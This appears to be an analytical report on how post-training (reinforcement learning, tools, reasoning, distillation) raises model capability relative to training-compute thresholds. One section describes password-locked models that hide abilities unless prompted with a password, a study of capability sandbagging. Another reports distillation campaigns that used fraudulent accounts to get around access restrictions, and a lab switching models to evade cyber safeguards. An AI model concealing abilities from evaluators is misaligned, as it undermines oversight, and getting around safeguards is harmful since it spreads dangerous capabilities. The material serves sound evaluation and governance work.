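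*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports "grokking" during reinforcement learning on families of synthetic programming problems, where a model makes little progress for a long time and then suddenly learns the general method. A reviewer who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that the model could not learn the method.

Invented tasks allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls what the model knows beforehand. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 41275 into 12754 and then 42754. Qu taught small models both operations separately until they made almost no mistakes, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. Every model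 then got the same 150 GRPO updates.

| Model and worked sequences seen | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

Qu's explanation largely reconciles the two camps. Reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more reliable when the starting model already succeeds often, as Yue and colleagues found. When successes are rare, it can also raise pass@64, so the model can solve problems it almost never solved before. If the model never succeeds, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce, so the model doesn't improve even if it has mastered every step.

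Gemma, a small Google model, is the worrying case for anyone relying on examining base models. It failed all 9,600 attempts in the test before training, but solved almost half the problems on the first try after training. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A test of 9,600 attempts would miss an ability that rare almost two-thirds of the time.

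Other synthetic experiments give conflicting results on how much reinforcement learning can build from separate skills. Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned, through reinforcement learning alone, to combine two functions they already knew. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five steps only if they had first seen worked examples of two-step chains. Rare successes may explain the difference, as they did for Gemma. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models handled puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and found solutions with structures they hadn't seen.

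These gains seem to have a limit. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on individual maths skills, but in most settings accuracy was near zero on problems that needed a different strategy. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy in training but use a brittle substitute when the problems change.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only after reinforcement learning and presents them as evidence of new reasoning. But two of them could easily be habits of presentation, since one responds to the sentence that introduces the final answer and the other to the phrase "we can write".

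### Password-locked models

None of these experiments can show how much hidden ability a base model had, because nobody knows the true amount. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the full ability without the password.

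On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and in some cases an example of one task unlocked abilities behind a different password.

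Even a hundred passes over a thousand-token solution would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a model of this size, or ten seconds on an H100. Any compute threshold low enough to catch that would also catch nearly everything else people do with a model.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Training on a weaker model's solutions left performance well below the maximum, however many solutions were used. This makes it harder to test for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples. Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the programming ability. It did poorly on mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that it hardly ever found a correct answer.

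Abilities hidden by fine-tuning are probably easier to recover than those hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model before hiding it, so it was easy to bring out again. When they built the lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still little. The experiment also covers only abilities that a prompt could bring out, not those that a model can acquire only with tools or a long training run.

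### Why a reliable first attempt matters

Gains from training with random rewards mostly fail to carry over to tests newer than the model. Gains from correct rewards do carry over, as R1-Zero's result on the 2024 Chinese olympiad suggests, but for several models the advantage over the base model disappears when the base model gets a few hundred attempts at each problem. These results do not show that such training is harmless.

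A user benefits from 256 attempts only if she can tell which one is right. With a maths answer key or a set of software tests, a computer can do the checking, and the user pays for 256 answers instead of one. Without a checker, she has 256 answers that mostly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

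Reliability matters even more on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will finish about one task in 200. At 99% per step, it will finish 61%. Training that only made each step more reliable would turn a model that can't do the task into one that usually can, without teaching it any new step.

Failed attempts can also have bad consequences. An intruder who tries 256 ways into a computer system is likely to set off an alarm, and a chemist who follows 256 candidate recipes will run out of materials or injure herself. But an intruder with a private copy of the system can fail as often as she likes and keep the one method that works. For that kind of attack, a base model with a low success rate may be dangerous even without further training.

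## Estimates that convert the gains into training compute

A twenty-point gain on AIME may be very different from a twenty-point gain on GPQA Diamond, and neither figure shows whether a method stays within the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested for future post-training. To check that, researchers have to convert the points into training compute. The resulting measure, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

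### How the conversion works

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the calculation in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the method would reach that second score.
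4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the hard one because usually nobody has trained the larger model. Researchers instead plot the scores of plain models against their training compute, fit a curve, and read C′ off the curve.

Suppose three plain models from one family took 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They score 30%, 42% and 54% on a test, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. The developer teaches the middle model to use a search engine, which raises its score by 9 points, to 51%.

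**compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained ÷ points per tenfold increase) = 10^(9 ÷ 12) ≈ 5.6**

With the search engine, the middle model does as well as a plain model trained with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain from search and the gain from a tenfold increase in compute are both in the exponent, so small errors in either have a large effect on this estimate. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 6 points, the same 9-point gain would be equivalent to a 32-fold increase in compute.

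A straight line can't hold for long, because no score exceeds 100% and even random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a common alternative. Researchers first fit how a model's error in predicting text falls with scale, then convert that error into accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

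**accuracy = a ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (L₀ − L))) + d**

L is the prediction error, L₀ is the error at the steepest point of the curve, and b sets how steep the curve is. The floor is d, and a is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. Near the ceiling the curve is almost flat, so a gain of a few points there converts into a much larger factor of training compute than the same gain in the middle.

When there are too few models to fit a curve, Davidson and colleagues use a lower bound. If a small model with the method outscores a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

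### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimates. They applied these calculations to published results for five kinds of enhancement and ran no experiments of their own. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
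| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets a model to write out its steps | About 9 on two sets of maths problems | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that searches through possible next steps | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

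Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives the headline result as gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Less than 1% is typical, but some models exceed it. Fine-tuning took 2.5% of the base model's pre-training compute for Orca and about 10% for Minerva, a maths model that Google fine-tuned from PaLM.

In absolute terms, most of these training runs used very little compute. Toolformer's run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP and Orca's about 2 × 10²¹, both far below the illustrative scheme's logging threshold of 10²³. Minerva's run used roughly 2.5 × 10²³, so it would have been logged.

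The 1% also covers only training. In the verifier experiment, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and another copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, rated them. The top-rated solutions beat those of the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version, which took about 26 times as much compute to train. But writing and rating the solutions took 200 times as much inference compute as a single answer from the small model, and about eight times as much as one from the large model. Anyone with many problems to solve would therefore use less compute overall with the large model.

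These estimates also leave out human labour. Training a later version of the verifier on people's judgements of each step in a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. A model pre-trained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher, so the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8 ÷ 20), or about 8. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

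There has been little systematic measurement since then. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, tried to estimate how fast these gains grow. They concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on how enhancements combine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year, but notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023.

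### GPT-4o and o1

Reasoning models were a far more important enhancement than most of those in the survey. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a sigmoid relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to compute, then read off the compute at o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9x.

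Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other OpenAI reasoning models, on two maths tests as well as GPQA Diamond, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks most of these models used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

These estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. If it started from a better model, some of the 29 points came from that base, and the estimate for reasoning is too high. The assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added carries the same risk. Epoch AI didn't attempt an estimate for DeepSeek, partly because V3 had learned from an early version of R1, so it isn't a clean example of a model without reasoning training.

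Longer thinking accounts for a large part of the gain. Epoch AI separated its effect from that of reasoning training using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that the two contributed about equally. The factors multiply, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a little over threefold. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

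The choice of curve affects the estimate even more. Across a wider set of models, Epoch AI finds that scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, o1's 29-point gain would equate to about a 260-fold increase in training compute, rather than a 9-fold one.

Both curves are probably biased, in opposite directions. Newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so fitting scores to compute alone overstates the effect of compute and makes the gain from reasoning look smaller. The wider set includes recent small models that score well for their size because of better methods. Those models flatten the slope, which makes any gain look larger.

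A central estimate of ten is right at the edge of Heim and Koessler's margin, and it is uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction. These estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether the margin is wide enough, but they make it hard to argue that the margin is generous.

The gain seems fairly broad. Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark where it had results for both, and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. Two of the weak cases were writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with easily checked answers, and reasoning training suits those tasks best.

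### Trading training compute for inference compute

If longer thinking provides half the gain from reasoning models, a developer might be able to stay under a training compute threshold and make up the difference with inference compute. How well this works depends on how much inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in compute, and their warning that techniques and tasks vary too much for a precise general figure. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites this work for the estimate that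 ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Ord worried that developers would shift their spending to inference and that training thresholds would then catch little.

Ruiloba Portilla tested that worry with newer data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He wrote the analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international limit on training compute. He combined public test results with estimates of the models' training compute, grouped the models by that compute and by the number of tokens they generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

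To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 factors of ten). His token counts imply a lower rate, about 14 times as much (1.2 factors of ten). Both figures are consistent with the earlier work, but they come from a single score on one test.

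The true rate may be even lower, because he counts tokens rather than compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so each token takes less compute to generate. If it had a third as many parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take about five times as much compute.

The rest of the analysis is more reassuring about thresholds. In every period he examined, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. The latter also held for two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

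This limits how far a developer can get below a threshold. If each factor of ten saved in training requires 1.4 factors of ten more tokens, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 16,000 times as many tokens per task to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, and its scores would probably level off long before that. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise puts the useful range of the trade at a few factors of ten at most in many cases. A threshold set with enough margin would therefore still catch the models that can go furthest with extra inference compute.

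The analysis supports thresholds only in part, because on most of the tests newer models can use more tokens before their scores stop improving. They also score higher with the same number of tokens. A threshold that left enough room in 2024 may not leave enough in 2026. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which Land's system relied on.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to sample many answers to each question makes the best use of a training budget by training a smaller model on much more data than usual. Two models with the same training FLOP can therefore gain different amounts from extra inference compute, even though both fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold.

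The price of inference is also falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a combined index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. At 73 times a year, falling prices would offset a 25-fold increase in cost in about nine months. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also argues that the cost of a given level of ability falls rapidly. Part of the decline comes from newer and better models, so someone who keeps using an old model doesn't get the full saving.

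Ruiloba Portilla is less confident about another of Ord's arguments, that a developer could run a large amount of inference once to produce high-quality reasoning, then train a new model of similar size on it. Cheap inference makes this more practical, but public data can't show whether any company is doing it repeatedly.

### How far to trust the multipliers

A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the test used to measure it. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions, but it did not improve noticeably at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people chose which answers they preferred, but no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that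 people prefer. Extra pre-training tends to improve almost everything, so a method with a gain of 20 on one test improves a model much less overall than 20 times the training compute would.

A large multiplier can also mean that the plain models scale badly. The estimate of 9 for chain of thought came from PaLM, whose largest version Google had trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models, they got 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger plain model scored lower than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

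Extrapolation produces the most extreme estimates. Fitting a line to Minerva's results on a set of competition maths problems gives a 1,700-fold gain, and choosing the model's most common answer from many attempts raises it to 1,200,000-fold. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider some of these values implausible. Nobody could scale up a training run that much, because there isn't enough text. No multiplier exists for tasks that a plain model can't do at any size, such as running a chemistry experiment through laboratory equipment.

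The conversion also magnifies measurement errors. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined scaffolds that an automated process had improved, and on average attributed 54% of the measured gain to overfitting and another 14% to extra inference compute. If a scaffold appears to add 24 points on a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds 12, its compute-equivalent gain is a factor of 100. If 54% of those points come from overfitting, the remaining 11 correspond to a factor of only about 8.

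Gains from reinforcement learning depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning for models of 20 to 680 million parameters. As budgets grew, the best split gave a larger share to reinforcement learning, which kept raising pass@1. But for the larger models, reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it, while more pre-training could still raise it. A compute-equivalent gain based on pass@1 could therefore be large while one based on pass@16 was close to 1, as Yue and colleagues' results suggest.

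Several methods used together usually produce a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The best measurement comes from pre-training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, combined a series of design improvements and measured a 7.9-fold total gain, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7. Post-training methods may overlap in the same way. DeepMind added six techniques to its programming model AlphaCode one after another, and three of them lowered the score. All six together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, equivalent to only about a sixfold increase in training compute.

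The multiplier can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Previous research had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests the gap may exist because developers were building ever larger models and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale.

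Nobody has measured this systematically for post-training, and the existing results are mixed. Davidson and colleagues note that chain of thought helps large models more and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Distillation favours small models, because the largest have no stronger teacher. Weibo's and DeepSeek's cheapest large gains also came from small models, and those gains are especially hard to convert into training compute on GPQA Diamond. Most plain models trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP score close to random guessing on that test, so the curve of score against compute is nearly flat there and almost any improvement would produce an enormous multiplier.

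## What developers disclose and what is seen in the field

Most of the large, cheap gains so far have been in small models or models with little previous training in reasoning. The companies with the most advanced models made their early gains of this kind in 2024 and 2025, and have since spent far more on reinforcement learning. They rarely say how much, so outsiders rely on unlabelled charts, rough estimates and press reports.

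### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning models such as o1 then gave them a reason to shift compute towards post-training. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that increasing this spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Epoch AI cautions that he may not have had a particular model in mind, and that he could only guess what other companies were spending.

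OpenAI provided a better clue with a chart showing that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released about four months earlier. The chart doesn't show which kind of compute it counts. Epoch AI infers that it counts only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored about 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little total training could hardly have solved any of the problems.

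A stage that uses 1% as much compute as pre-training and grows tenfold every four months will catch up with pre-training in eight months. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget, which grows about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected this to happen within a year or so. It based its starting point for o1 on its own estimate for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's later GPU-hour figures suggest that estimate was at least four times too high, but a fourfold error would shift the catch-up date by less than three months.

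Compute for reinforcement learning seems to have caught up with compute for pre-training roughly on schedule. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that American firms were spending more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

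| Period | Reported size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A twentieth of US firms' computing resources | Hindustan Times, no source given |
| Until about September 2024 | All post-training about 1% of pre-training | Epoch AI's general estimate |
| January 2025 | Small at every company | Amodei's essay |
| July 2025 | About equal to pre-training for Grok 4 | xAI's chart |
| October 2026 | More than half of US firms' computing resources | Hindustan Times, no source given |

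The rows don't all measure the same thing. A firm's computing resources include those used for experiments and possibly the chips that serve its customers, whereas Epoch AI and xAI compare stages in the training of a single model. This could explain the fivefold difference between the first two rows. The trend is clear enough, but "more than half" is too vague to use in a calculation.

### Less training compute for a better model

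GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, which it says can cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model.

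These numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's accounts, but they show how the change affects a compute threshold. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply a price of about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, the old model takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one takes 1.1 × 10²⁵. Both go to outside review under the illustrative scheme, the new one only narrowly. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would catch the old model but miss the new one, even though they are equally capable.

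The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by the news site The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Part of that paid for experiments to find which problems and rewards work. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because testing them on one the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and compute. Reported totals like these cover research as a whole, so they don't show how much was spent on reinforcement learning.

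A small team that copies a published recipe avoids most of these costs, so a reasoning model can cost a few thousand dollars to train even if the method behind it cost billions to develop.

### Toby Ord's argument about scaling

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had looked like a bargain only because companies started from such a low base. His argument relies on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute:

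1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%.
2. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that it takes a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%.
3. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more pre-training.
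4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, times more reinforcement learning.

Up to GPT-4, each main GPT model used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before it. OpenAI's chart for o3 supports the second step, since the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold.

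Ord also explains why the early gains took so little extra compute. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, then ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or by 9%. Once both use 1 unit, the same tenfold increase yields about the same improvement but raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

The million-fold figure is much less certain than the reasoning behind the increase. It depends on one maths exam and on a rough estimate of how much extra inference matches a given increase in training, which Ord then squares. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts for GPQA Diamond imply that only about 250 times more inference is needed to match 100 times more pre-training. Squaring that gives about 63,000, a sixteenth of Ord's figure.

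Critics also questioned why the line for reinforcement learning should be less steep. Ord had pointed out that a model learns far less per unit of compute from a right-or-wrong reward than from predicting text. But if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, the whole line would shift without changing slope. The line would be flatter only if efficiency kept falling as training went on.

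Longer answers could have that effect. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute per step rises in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope. Ord worked this out in reply to a critic, who agreed and added that developers could limit the length of answers. The critic guessed that matching 100 times more pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which is 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten, instead of Ord's three times as many.

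Critics also object that Ord's comparison leaves out the main purpose of reinforcement learning. An older model's scores level off however long it reasons, and further training raises that plateau. Reinforcement learning can also teach skills that ordinary text doesn't contain, such as working through a long job with software tools. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning lets models make good use of longer reasoning, and considers this its main benefit. But users pay for that reasoning every time, and he doubts that most would pay 100 times more per question. His critics reply that people will pay much more for a model that can finish longer and more valuable jobs.

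Models have continued to improve since Ord wrote. On the same ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This is evidence against progress stopping soon, but Ord predicted only that compute would contribute less to it. OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning either model had, so the scores can't show whether he was right about how much compute such gains require.

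The first gains from reinforcement learning therefore take little compute, but staying at the frontier takes a lot. A compute rule can easily catch the large runs. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train and its reinforcement learning takes as much again, the reinforcement learning alone qualifies for the top tier. The rule is more likely to miss a short run that teaches a leading model one more skill, or an outsider's run that starts from a model somebody else has released.

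### The campaigns that American companies report

A developer can avoid much of the cost of reinforcement learning by training on the outputs of a model that has already been through it. In February 2026, three American companies said that others were training on their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Google described an operation that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

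Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

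Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported numbers more than ten times as large. The daily averages in the table assume each campaign ran for the whole period given.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
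| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and another Chinese company, SenseTime, but gave no counts for them in September. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A provider can't trace a sale like that in its own logs, so the number of exchanges used for training could be higher than Anthropic's counts.

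It could also be much lower, because an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering.

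Even the largest campaign would imply only a moderate amount of training compute. If Alibaba turned all 151 million exchanges into examples of about 5,400 tokens each, the length DeepSeek used for its distilled models, it would have about 8 × 10¹¹ tokens. One pass over them with a model that has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The illustrative scheme would require this run to be logged but not sent for outside review, unless it also counted the compute behind the base model or the teacher. The real run was probably smaller, since developers usually discard most of what they collect. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on only 800,000 examples.

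### How far the attributions can be trusted

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers more accurately than anyone else, but identifying who sent them is harder. In February, Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It matched some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced others to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

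This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic describes it only in general terms, so outsiders can't check it. Different laboratories also used some of the same middlemen. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore be right that a laboratory took part but wrong about how many exchanges came from it.

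Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that people had wrongly taken the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress as evidence that the restrictions don't work, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Request logs can't establish this causal claim. They show that a laboratory sent the questions, but not what it trained with the answers or how much its model improved as a result.

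Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a model distilled from a leading one can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the training data has little to do with either subject. The September report gives no scores, model sizes or comparison models for this research. The claim about dangerous capabilities is plausible, since fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked other areas in the experiments with password-locked models. If it is correct, reviewers can't rely on checking the training data for dangerous subjects and will have to test the distilled model.

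One case in the September report directly involves a dangerous ability. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect solutions to hacking exercises from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model with weaker protection. The report doesn't say whether GLM 5.3 became better at hacking.

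### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made similar charges in a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies said these companies had been taking outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

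The agencies put the total at billions of tokens from millions of interactions. Anthropic alone reported nearly 190 million exchanges between March and July, which would amount to nearly 19 billion tokens at only 100 tokens each. The agencies' wording is consistent with these figures but too vague to confirm them.

The advisory also challenged DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). It said the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, which comes to about $5.4 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The $5.6 million is therefore believable as the cost of that run, but it is a poor guide to the cost of developing the model.

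Paying for the data would have added less than 2% to the $5.6 million figure, since ten billion tokens cost $100,000 at $10 per million, the price OpenAI charged for GPT-5's output. The figure also leaves out a larger cost, that of training the teacher, which the American companies paid. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies said more broadly that distillation reduces the compute, electricity and basic research that a developer needs.

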